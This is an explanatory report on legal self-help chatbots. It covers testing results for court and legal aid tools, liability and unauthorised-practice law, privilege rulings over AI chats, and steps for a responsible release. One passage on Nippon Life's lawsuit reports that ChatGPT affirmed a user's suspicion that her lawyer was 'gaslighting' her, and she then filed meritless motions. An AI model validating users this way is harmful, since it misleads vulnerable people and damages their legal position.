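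The team used the same questions to improve Beagle+ and to test it, so the chatbot would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that accuracy rose from 70% with GPT-3.5 to 99% after further work. Those figures differ from the published test, which rated 83% and 98% of replies safe, and may come from a different sample. An early version of Beagle+ reinforced the common but false belief that private car sales are always final. The chatbot now uses a much newer model, ChatGPT-5.4, so the 2023 scores are better evidence of the value of testing than of the chatbot's current accuracy.

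Alaska's courts chose an even narrower subject for the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which answers questions only about probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. It draws on the court's self-help pages and links to the ones behind each answer, according to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*. Its designers had it ask about the type of probate and the value of the estate when a user posed a question such as whether they needed to go to court.

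AVA still made things up despite these limits. In testing, it told people who needed legal help to try the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that the project was planned for three months and took well over a year. The team had wanted AVA to match the court's human helpers but gave up that goal because AVA's answers were sometimes inaccurate or incomplete.

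AVA's team began with 91 test questions but found that grading the answers by hand took too long. It settled on 16, according to NBC News, or 15, according to Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). A short test can miss a lot. If a chatbot answers n randomly chosen questions correctly, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

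1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 3% for 91 questions and about 17% for 16. AVA's 16 questions were not random and included some it had previously got wrong, so passing them is better evidence than the formula suggests. It is still little evidence about questions nobody thought to include.

Staff time is the main expense of such tools. Twenty questions to AVA cost only about 11 cents under one technical setup. Runyon (2025), in *Chatbots for justice*, advises organisations to set aside at least 30% of one employee's time for content and checking, and 30% of another's for technical work. Even a small charity might be able to spare that much staff time, but it could never check thousands of individual replies.

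In *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*, Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues (2026) studied a court chatbot for people with family law or probate cases. They rated its answers in 1,462 sessions with real users on a five-point scale. Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) reports that about 46% were helpful and gave the user a next step, while 1%, or roughly 15 sessions, could have caused harm if the user had followed them. Most of the other answers were therefore harmless but less useful than they should have been. The auditors recommended that the chatbot get better at recognising dangerous situations, in which it should suggest calling the emergency services or child protection. Their ratings don't cover what users did next.

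### Fixed questions and free text

A tool can also follow fixed rules. JusticeBot, which Hannes Westermann and Karim Benyekhlef developed for tenants and landlords in Quebec, takes users through set questions to the relevant law and similar past cases. Such a tool can't skip a question its designers included. If the tenant used one for evictions, it could require the date on her court papers and then calculate her deadline by rule. But it can't help with a problem its designers didn't foresee.

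Some courts will offer both approaches. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes the Litigant Portal, which the non-profit Free Law Project is building with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. Users can press buttons to go through a legal process step by step or ask an AI assistant that draws on the same court-approved content.

Lauritsen and Westermann (2025), in *In With the Old*, propose putting a language model inside the form. They start from a free online questionnaire for people in Washington State who want a court order against domestic violence. Conventional software fills in the court forms from the answers, but halfway through, the user reaches a large empty box and has to describe what happened. A button beside the box would open a chat, which would work as follows:

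1. The model summarises what the user has already entered and checks which language they prefer.
2. It asks questions to gather the facts that a good statement needs.
3. It writes a draft and asks whether the draft is accurate and complete.
4. If the user changes anything, the model checks the new version against the requirements.
5. The finished text goes into the box, and the conventional software assembles the documents.

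In one variation, a legal aid lawyer uses the model's comments on the draft to review the answers. Westermann had earlier worked with Quinten Steenhuis on using language models for intake, the first interview at a legal aid office, where follow-up questions are also essential.

The combined system is a thought experiment, but Lauritsen and Westermann tested the redrafting part with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. They wrote five flawed texts for each of three documents. They gave the model the requirements and answered its questions about whatever was missing, and the model then produced a corrected text.

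| Document | Questions covered every gap | Corrected text met the requirements | No invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's complaint about an apartment | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Contract to sell goods | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Employment contract from a fixed template | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With five texts per document, these results can only suggest where problems lie. In discussing the sale contracts, the researchers also state that all five corrected texts contained everything required. The model did best on the tenant's complaint, where its questions covered whether and how she had contacted the landlord and whether he had replied. The tenant in Colorado left out those facts. The model did worst on the employment contract because it changed wording that should have stayed fixed. This supports the proposal to have the model help with the story and conventional software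 control the rest of the form.

The perfect score for avoiding invented facts depends on a generous definition. When told that a leak had ruined a computer, the model added that the computer was essential for work and that its loss had caused "significant inconvenience". Such additions might be harmless in a letter to a landlord, but in a statement to a court about domestic violence they could give the other side a way to attack the user's honesty. Asking the user to confirm the draft is a weak safeguard if they are frightened and the draft sounds better than anything they could write.

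*LegalWebAgent* (Tan and Benyekhlef, 2025) let a model browse websites, complete forms and book appointments for people in Quebec. The three models tested completed an average of 84.4% of 15 tasks. All three filled in the only legal form, which was on a practice site, but two failed one of the two bookings. Nobody intervened once a task had begun, so in a real case a mistake could reach the court before the user saw it.

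### A trial that follows the clients

A randomised trial in the London borough of Southwark should show whether a public chatbot changes what happens to people. The chatbot, Housing Helper, gives advice on housing problems and drafts letters to landlords, using trusted sources such as Citizens Advice and the housing charity Shelter. The council identifies residents who might benefit, and half of them, chosen at random, are offered the chatbot. About 9,000 households will take part, according to NomadIT. The Centre for Homelessness Impact expects results in spring 2027, according to its *AI chatbot to offer housing advice*.

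The researchers will measure whether offering the chatbot reduces the number of households to which the council owes a legal duty because of homelessness. This measure is much closer to what clients need than an adviser's confidence, but it could mislead. Good advice might prompt more people to claim help the council already owes them, which would make the chatbot look harmful. Bad advice might put people off applying, which would make it look successful. The effect may also be hard to detect, because if only a fifth of the households offered the chatbot use it, the average difference between the two groups will be only a fifth of its effect on those who do.

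## Who answers for a wrong answer

If the tenant is told she has longer to respond to the court papers than she really does, she may lose her home by default judgment, whoever made the mistake. Her chance of compensation depends heavily on who made it.

| Who gave her the wrong deadline | Who might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A private lawyer | The lawyer or an insurer | She must prove that the mistake cost her the case |
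| A legal aid charity | The charity or an insurer | The same |
| A court website | Probably nobody | Governments are immune from most such claims |
| A chatbot company | The company, perhaps up to a small cap | Its terms of use, and doubt about whether it owed her any duty |

### The same mistake from four sources

A client can sue a lawyer for malpractice, and American professional rules generally stop lawyers from limiting that liability in advance unless the client has separate legal advice. Oregon and Idaho require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, but most states don't, so a client may win against a lawyer who can't pay. Law firms in England and Wales must have insurance.

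The tenant would also have to prove that the mistake caused her loss. In most American states, she must show that she would probably have won if she had responded on time. If she had only a 20% chance of defeating a $3,000 claim for rent, she would recover nothing for the rent. An English court could instead value her lost chance at $600, which is 20% of $3,000. Few lawyers would take a malpractice case for that amount.

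Lawyers at a legal aid charity owe clients who pay nothing the same care as clients who pay. Federal law shields unpaid volunteers from most claims of ordinary negligence, but the charity can still be liable. A caseworker who copied the wrong date from a chatbot would not shift responsibility to the chatbot's developer.

She would be very unlikely to recover money in court. Colorado's governmental immunity law lets people sue public bodies for injuries only in listed situations, which include crashes involving public vehicles but not wrong information on a website.

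Chatbot companies use contracts to limit their liability. In 2025 OpenAI's standard terms capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater, so someone who paid $20 a month could claim at most $240. The terms also warned against using answers as a substitute for professional advice. A court might refuse to enforce a cap it considered unfair, but the tenant would still need a valid claim. American courts are reluctant to award damages for careless statements that cause only financial loss, unless the speaker had a special relationship with the listener, as a lawyer does with a client.

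Her best remedy may be to ask the judge to reopen the eviction case. Judges can set aside a default judgment for "excusable neglect", and might be more sympathetic if the court's own website had misled her. She would have to act quickly, perhaps before she had moved out.

### Consumer protection and product liability

Consumer protection law and product liability law both have large gaps for someone in the tenant's position, though Markovich and Ebron, who favour early release, regard them as a robust safeguard.

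Consumers have the strongest claims when a company misinforms them about its own product. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements and awarded him about C$650. The airline controlled the discount policy and had an obvious duty to describe it accurately, whereas a chatbot company doesn't control Colorado's eviction deadlines.

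The main American enforcement action against a legal chatbot was also about a company's description of its own product. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) said the company had neither tested whether the tool performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired attorneys to check its legal features. The final order of January 2025 requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

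One advocacy group asked for the order to require clear warnings about inaccurate advice, and another asked for it to require audits before and after release. The FTC (2025) refused both requests, reasoning that a ban on unsupported claims was enough. The order therefore restricts what DoNotPay can claim about its advice but sets no standard for the advice itself. Such an order would have little effect on a company that gave the same answers without comparing its product to a lawyer.

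State consumer protection laws may reach further. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases on 14 October 2026. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) summarises the accusations as hurting children and deceiving adults. The cases do not focus on legal advice, but a ruling on how far OpenAI deceived adults could affect people who relied on ChatGPT for such advice.

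Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (Austin, 2026) reports that a California court has coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous. One obstacle to such claims is that American courts have usually treated information differently from physical goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book were not a product. The court suggested, however, that software that failed to work as designed might be a product.

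Even if courts classify ChatGPT as a product, product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, and seldom purely financial loss. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing her medication. Product liability is meant to compensate for a death, but not for a default judgment for rent. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software but covers only death, injury, psychological harm, and damage to property or data.

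### Unauthorised practice and software

Rules on unauthorised practice penalise an unlicensed adviser even when the advice is correct. Until chatbots arrived, courts and legislatures mostly had to decide how much a program could do before it counted as practising law. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the seller of a bankruptcy website had practised law without a licence, because the software chose which legal exemptions to claim and where to put customers' information. Texas took the opposite approach. After a court blocked sales of the program Quicken Family Lawyer in 1999, the legislature exempted software that clearly warns that it is no substitute for a lawyer.

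A 2016 North Carolina law lets a company sell interactive legal forms if a lawyer licensed in the state has reviewed each template. It also bars the company from disclaiming liability, so customers who give up the protection of a licensed adviser can still claim damages. The law doesn't fit chatbots well, since a lawyer can review a template in advance but not every answer a chatbot might write.

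The history of the rules supports both their defenders and their critics. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an 1841 case in which an Illinois court refused a brief signed by an unlicensed agent. The court viewed licensing as protection against the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". By the late 1800s, corporations were doing legal paperwork and competing with lawyers for business. In 1917, Illinois banned them from providing legal services.

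Defenders of the rules can point out that licensing screens advisers before anyone relies on them, while a lawsuit comes afterwards, if at all. Critics already see the rules as protecting lawyers' income, and they can add that the rules burden some developers more than others. A charity that builds an eviction tool for one state makes its purpose obvious and may not be able to afford a lawsuit, while a company with a general chatbot can answer the same questions and maintain that it offers no legal service.

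This last criticism is hard to dismiss. Escher and colleagues found that leading chatbots often gave help that only lawyers may legally give, so the rules haven't prevented such advice. But uneven enforcement is as much a reason to apply the rules to large companies as to repeal them. And if a state repealed them without creating a duty of care, a tenant given a wrong deadline by a chatbot would still have nobody to sue.

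### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

A federal court in Chicago may soon decide whether the rules apply to a general chatbot. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life, an insurer. About a year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she had signed away the right. According to the lawsuit, she uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had been "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT's answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to draft a motion to reopen the case. When the court refused, she filed a second lawsuit.

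The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* counts 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements in the first case. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, practising law without a licence and helping Dela Torre abuse the court process. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

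OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). It also argues that people who misuse the chatbot to file faulty motions are responsible for them. Courts already penalise litigants for false citations. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice but has no knowledge or intent. Nippon answers that a company is responsible for its tools, and that OpenAI showed its own intent in how it trained the model.

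Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for promoting ChatGPT's legal usefulness while calling it a mere predictor of words. The two positions are less contradictory than Kalish suggests, since a legal textbook is also useful without having intentions. Lack of intent is a good defence against the settlement contract claim, which requires proof that OpenAI meant to interfere. It is a weaker defence against the unauthorised practice claim, where the main question is what service OpenAI provided. Nippon may have weakened its case by suing under the older Illinois statute, written for unlicensed individuals, instead of the 1917 ban on corporations practising law. The case was still pending in October 2026.

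The plaintiff, the insurer Nippon, is the opponent of the chatbot's user, Dela Torre. If Nippon wins, it will collect the money, and Dela Torre, who may have been badly misled, will get none of it. A landlord could try the same theory against a company whose chatbot had helped a tenant file a long and mistaken defence. Such lawsuits would give companies a reason to make chatbots refuse legal questions, but they would not compensate tenants for wrong answers.

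### New York's bill on professional advice

A bill introduced in New York's legislature in April 2025 would have banned chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unauthorised practice if it came from a person, and would have let users sue over violations. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that users could have recovered their actual losses, and that telling them they were talking to a machine would not have protected the company.

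A committee of New York lawyers supported the bill in the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), arguing that such tools can mislead the public. But it objected to putting law, medicine, interior design and other professions under one rule. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs an AI company, called the bill vague and overbroad in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). Roberts predicted that companies would disable useful features, which would hurt people without lawyers most.

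Roberts also objected that the bill exempted developers who license their models to others. The exemption would not have covered OpenAI as the operator of ChatGPT, but if a charity had built a housing chatbot on OpenAI's model, the charity, not OpenAI, would have been liable. The bill would therefore have put careful small providers at particular risk.

The senators narrowed the bill in May 2026. As amended, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025) would bar a company from knowingly letting its chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. Only the attorney general could sue, for penalties of up to $15,000 a day. If a chatbot gave the tenant a wrong deadline without posing as a lawyer, the company probably would not have broken this rule, and she could not sue under it even if the company had.

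The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*, and the legislature adjourned that week without passing it. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it for the legislature elected in November 2026 to consider it. The chatbot law that New York's governor signed in October concerns companion chatbots and children, not professional advice.

### Sandboxes and an AI law firm

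Some states allow new kinds of legal provider under supervision. Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox in 2020, where approved companies can offer services the usual rules forbid if they report data on harm to consumers. It later restricted entry to favour services for people poorly served by the existing market. Arizona went further in 2021, when it began licensing law firms owned by people who aren't lawyers. Washington State's Supreme Court approved its own pilot in December 2024.

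A non-prosecution policy is simpler. The office that enforces the practice rules announces that it won't act against tools that meet certain conditions, such as clear warnings or review by a lawyer. A charity can rely on the policy without a long application, but a new official could withdraw it. The policy also wouldn't stop private opponents from bringing a lawsuit like Nippon's.

In England and Wales, by contrast, anyone may give legal advice, and only a few activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorisation. Garfield AI needed approval because it takes clients through the small claims process to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority announced its approval in May 2025. The system may not propose case law, because the regulator saw a high risk of hallucination there, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors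 remain responsible for its work, and the firm must carry insurance.

Garfield's clients therefore have someone to sue, while users of a general chatbot may not. But Garfield's clients are creditors, and the people they pursue often have no lawyer and might turn to a free chatbot, for which no solicitor is accountable.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates some legal tools before they cause harm. Its high-risk category for the administration of justice covers systems intended for use by judicial authorities, or on their behalf, to help research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The category excludes routine office work, such as removing names from judgments.

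Advice to laypeople also falls outside this high-risk heading. A chatbot that helps a tenant answer her landlord is not high-risk under it, even if she files the chatbot's draft in court. The same is probably true of a court's public help page, because the page doesn't help a judge decide a case. Separate high-risk categories cover some official decisions on asylum and public benefits.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year delayed them until 2 December 2027. They cover the corpus behind a judge's research tool, which counts as high-risk, but not the one behind a tenant's chatbot. The tenant is entitled to know that she is talking to a machine, unless that is obvious.

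### Whether chats stay private

In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged. Privilege normally protects a client's conversations with a lawyer from disclosure. The defendant, Bradley Heppner, was facing fraud charges and had lawyers, but he used the chatbot on his own initiative to prepare about 31 documents on his defence. The FBI seized them when it searched his home.

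Rakoff (2026) gave three reasons for his ruling in *United States v. Heppner*. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to third parties. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice, since Claude disclaimed giving any. A disclaimer that helps protect a company from liability can also weaken a user's claim to privacy.

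Rakoff also rejected work-product protection, which covers material that a party or lawyer prepares for litigation. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and the documents did not reflect their strategy. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed him to use it, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that the ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide.

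Courts have been more protective of people who represent themselves in civil cases. *AI Discovery After Heppner* (Gregg and Clinton, 2026) describes rulings from Michigan, Colorado and New York that treated such litigants' AI chats as work product. The Michigan judge, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, regarded the chats as a record of the plaintiff's own thinking. In Colorado, Judge Braswell reasoned in *Morgan v. V2X* that a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate, so no lawyer needs to have directed the chats. The New York judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a defendant's prompts.

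Sharing work product with a chatbot company does not necessarily end its protection, which is normally lost only when the material reaches an opponent or is likely to. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Texas business court applied the same reasoning to a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations.

The tenant's chats after she received court papers therefore have a reasonable chance of protection, though none of these rulings would bind a Colorado eviction judge. Her earlier chats are at greater risk. If she asked in November how to get her heating fixed, before she expected a lawsuit, her landlord could argue that she was not preparing for litigation. He could then use a message saying she had never complained in writing as evidence against her.

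According to Mondaq's *AI on Trial*, Braswell's order in *Morgan* also bars the parties from entering confidential case material into a chatbot unless the provider has agreed by contract not to train on it or disclose it, and lets users delete it. Free consumer chatbots often come without such a contract, so a self-represented litigant may have to pay for a business service or leave those documents out.

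## What a responsible release requires

A tenant who acts on a wrong answer will rarely recover her losses, so her protection depends mostly on what the provider does before release and while the tool is in use. Suppose a legal aid organisation in Colorado has to turn away half of the tenants who call about an eviction. It wants to offer them an online assistant that explains their deadline, their possible defences and how to respond to the court.

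Building a working demonstration is now easier than making a tool ready for release. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a Stanford course in which five student teams built tools with three legal aid groups between January and June 2026. Every team had a live prototype within weeks, but none of the tools was ready for wide release by the summer. The course's criteria were accuracy, ease of use, human oversight, fit with the organisation's work, and upkeep. The order of testing matters, as one team found when it tested several of these at once, discovered an error in its legal rules during a usability test, and lost about two weeks repeating the accuracy tests.

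### Choosing and documenting the sources

The organisation has to decide which documents the assistant may draw on. For each one, it should record the source, the jurisdiction, the dates when the text was in force, who last checked it and what it leaves out. Koenecke and colleagues consider dates, jurisdiction and links to later rulings vital. They also warn that bad scans can leave line numbers in the middle of sentences.

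The model should rely little on old judgments, since they omit most tenants' disputes and often state law that no longer applies. Current statutes, the court's own forms and guidance reviewed by a lawyer are safer sources. If an important rule comes from a judgment, a lawyer can explain it on a guidance page so that the model doesn't have to interpret the opinion.

A Stanford team's tool for helping tenants reopen eviction cases they lost by default strictly limits what the model writes. Hagan and Al Haider explain that it takes every citation and legal argument from templates that attorneys have reviewed. The model writes only the tenant's account of what happened, and each sentence must trace back to something the tenant said or uploaded. This should prevent invented cases, although the tool could still choose the wrong template.

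The organisation should then compare its documents with the problems tenants have. Staff could check whether a current page answers each of 200 recent hotline questions. The figures below are invented.

| Subject | Questions | Answered by a current page |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid rent | 90 | 81 (90%) |
| Repairs and heating | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Housing vouchers | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| Lockouts | 20 | 18 (90%) |
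| Mobile-home lots | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| All | 200 | 142 (71%) |

The total of 71% doesn't show how little the assistant could do for someone who rents a mobile-home lot. The organisation can write the missing pages or have the assistant refer those tenants to a person.

Hotline records have selection bias too. One of the Stanford course's partners runs a housing line that is open only part of the week, and many callers hang up before anyone answers. The organisation should therefore also compare its callers with the county's eviction filings to see which neighbourhoods and kinds of tenancy rarely appear among callers.

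### Protecting people in case files

Closed eviction files are a useful source because they show how tenants describe their problems, but they also contain medical and immigration details and accounts of domestic violence. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and, as Koenecke and colleagues point out, can't know or control what an AI company does with the documents they upload. A contract can forbid the company to keep the documents, but the lawyers would still have to trust it to comply.

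Removing names only partly solves the problem. The name-finding programs in the child-protection study described earlier missed more names of Black clients than of white clients, so an organisation that relied on one would expose Black clients more often. Even without a name, a neighbour might recognise a family from the town, the month and a child's illness. It is safer to keep the files out of the corpus and use them only to count problems and help staff write fictional test questions.

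The assistant can also create new sensitive records. Partway through the course, the team working on eviction notices found that its prototype was storing tenants' names, addresses, contact details and incomes. The team had copied the usual questions from intake forms without asking whether it needed the answers. Working out a deadline requires the court and the dates on the papers, but not the tenant's name.

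Alaska's courts tell users of AVA, their probate chatbot, not to enter any personal information, but they do keep transcripts, which outside organisations may audit. An eviction assistant has a good reason to keep users' phone numbers, because the organisation running it can't warn tenants about a wrong deadline unless it can reach them. It could invite users to leave a number, store it separately from the conversation, and delete both after a fixed period. Deleting them would also limit what a landlord could later demand in court.

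### Testing for dangerous omissions

Test questions should come from tenants in their own words, even when they contain typos or omit dates. Staff can collect them from callers who agree, and should keep some hidden from the developers for a final test, preferably recent ones. Chalkidis and colleagues tested their models on later cases than those used for training, which helps show whether a tool still works after the law and the disputes have changed.

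The Stanford team that built a telephone intake system tested it in four rounds, first with invented callers, then with volunteers playing those callers, then with the legal aid group's own staff, and finally with deliberate attempts to break it. The staff found three problems that earlier rounds had missed: a Spanish conversation that broke down, a case sent to the wrong place, and an eligible caller rejected too early. This is one team's experience, but it is good evidence against relying on invented users alone.

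Even realistic tests can miss how people behave under stress. Students who played tenants in a quiet classroom understood one of the tools but seemed ready to trust its output without checking. A tenant who expects to be locked out within days may be even less likely to check.

Average scores can hide dangerous answers, so the intake team concluded that some errors should disqualify a tool, however well it does otherwise. For an eviction assistant, these would include giving a wrong deadline, telling a tenant she can ignore court papers, and missing a defence that her facts support. Graders need a written list of what each answer must contain, because omissions are easy to miss. If a tenant writes that her landlord is kicking her out, an answer that explained repair law very well would still fail unless it included a question about whether she had received court papers.

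Lawyers may disagree about what counts as an error. When two experienced reviewers labelled the same fictional eviction notices for a Stanford team, they disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the model. The organisation should therefore have two lawyers grade a sample independently and resolve any disagreements before it attributes errors to the assistant.

### Comparing it with other help

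In Legal Talk Network's *Why Is Legal Aid Embracing AI Faster Than Other Legal Professionals* (2025), Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation suggests that doubters may accept a tool if its error rate is no higher than a person's. That standard is sensible when the tool would replace a person. But the tenants in this example have already failed to reach a person, so the organisation should also put its test questions to a free general chatbot and a search engine. Graders should not know which source produced which answer.

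For some tenants, the alternative to an automated tool is no help at all, which is a very low standard to beat. The Stanford team that built a tool for reopening eviction cases decided that this comparison can justify building a tool and is the right way to measure its effect, but can't justify releasing it unsupervised when its failures are predictable. The team had found that stressed users trusted polished documents they couldn't check, so it turned its public app into a tool for staff.

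That was a reasonable decision for a tool that writes sworn statements. It is too strict as a general rule, because every form of legal help has some predictable failures. If a fair test showed that fewer tenants lost their homes with an assistant, withholding it would also do predictable harm.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the assistant makes no serious error on 300 questions. By the formula used earlier for AVA's test, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence is

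1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%

An assistant that made a serious error in 1% of conversations would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If 5,000 tenants each used it once a year, about 50 would encounter a serious error. To lower the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate from about 1% to 0.1%, the organisation would need about 3,000 tests without a serious error. A single serious error in 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%. These figures apply only if the test questions are a random sample of what tenants will ask.

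Comparing two groups takes more tests. Suppose the organisation wants to know whether the assistant makes more errors in Spanish than in English. The number of questions needed in each language is

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With error rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 435. The same formula gives the number of tenants a trial would need to detect a change from Hawaii's 45% default judgment rate.

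| Difference to detect | Number needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Errors in 5% and 10% of answers | about 435 |
| Errors in 5% and 7% of answers | about 2,210 |
| Default judgments in 45% and 35% of cases | about 375 |
| Default judgments in 45% and 40% of cases | about 1,530 |

If the organisation split its original 300 questions evenly between the two languages, it would have less than a 40% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 5% and 10%. A finding of no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant serves Spanish speakers equally well. Asking the same questions in both languages usually reduces the number needed, because the two answers to each question can be compared directly.

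### Answering, asking and referring

Ordinary software should calculate the tenant's deadline and put it at the top of the reply. If she hasn't given the date on her papers, the assistant should ask for it and give no deadline until she does.

*On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) evaluated a system that asks people about their legal problems to find the right kind of help. Cheap models classified the problems well, but writing good follow-up questions in plain language seemed to require a more expensive one. An organisation that chose its model on classification scores alone could save money but end up with an assistant that asks tenants confusing questions.

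The assistant also has to retain the user's replies. In one Stanford prototype, a tenant might ask early on to keep an emotional support animal, and after a long conversation the model might produce a professional-looking letter that left the request out. The team addressed this by saving each important fact in a separate record and generating the letter from that record. An eviction assistant could save what a tenant says about her phone calls to her landlord in the same way.

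When the assistant can't answer a tenant's question, it should connect the tenant with a person. The telephone team stopped its system from rejecting callers and had it flag doubtful cases for staff instead. A referral doesn't help if nobody is available to take it, so the organisation should reserve some appointments for tenants whose deadlines are close.

The assistant should understand plain language as well as write it. *Court Chatbots* (Souza and Zarnow, 2024) shows a Florida court's chatbot that recognized "My landlord won't do anything about the leak in my apartment" as a landlord and tenant matter but had no answer to it. The assistant's tone needs testing too. According to NBC News, test users of early versions of AVA told the team they were tired of its condolences.

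### Staged release and withdrawal

Hagan and Al Haider recommend that test results determine who may use a tool and under what supervision, instead of producing a single pass or fail. The organisation could set stages like these:

| Stage | Users | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff, with test questions | No serious error in 300 unseen questions |
| 2 | Staff, with real callers | Outside lawyers find no serious error that staff missed in a sample |
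| 3 | Half of the tenants turned away in one county, chosen at random | Fewer default judgments than among the other half |
| 4 | Tenants across the state | Regular checks continue |

The county may be too small to meet the third condition with much certainty. If so, the organisation could add other counties before opening the assistant to everyone.

After release, the law will change and suppliers will retire models. The eviction notice team designed its tool so that each legal rule is a short paragraph in plain English, which a lawyer can edit without touching the code. After each edit, the tool must pass its test questions again before the new version goes live. The organisation should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model.

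Users need an easy way to report mistakes, but many will go unreported, so staff should also read a random sample of conversations. If 1% of conversations contain a serious error, a sample of 100 a month has a 63% chance of including at least one in a given month and a 95% chance over three months.

The organisation should decide before release what would make it withdraw the assistant, for example:

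- The assistant gives a wrong deadline, and staff can't find and fix the cause within a day.
- A new eviction law takes effect before a lawyer has updated the relevant pages.
- The organisation can no longer pay someone to check the conversations.

Written conditions for switching the assistant off would make a delay like New York City's with its MyCity chatbot harder to defend. They must also name someone with the authority to act. One Stanford team assumed for most of the course that its main contact could approve a pilot, and learned near the end that someone else made that decision. If the organisation switches the assistant off, the page should still show how to find the court date and whom to call.

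### Where published standards differ

Published standards would help the organisation with different parts of this work. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* began with 22 criteria for answers to legal questions, on matters such as deadlines, missing facts, referrals and demographic bias. Souza and Zarnow wrote their guide to court chatbots for the National Center for State Courts. The Legal Services Corporation focuses on the office that runs the tool. It uses *Technologies That Should Be in Place in a Legal Aid Office Today* in its regular reviews of the groups it funds, which number 130 according to LawNext's *LSC Issues Blueprint for Narrowing the Justice Gap Through Technology Innovation* (2026). The UK Government's AI playbook for public bodies has sections on assurance, risk and ethics.

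| Body | What the standard covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Legal Design Lab | The quality of an answer | Interviews and rating exercises with experts and the public |
| National Center for State Courts | The design and upkeep of a court chatbot | Examples from courts and professional experience |
| Legal Services Corporation | An office's technology, security and policies | Consultation with lawyers, courts and technology experts |
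| UK Government | AI projects across the public sector | Consultation and case studies |

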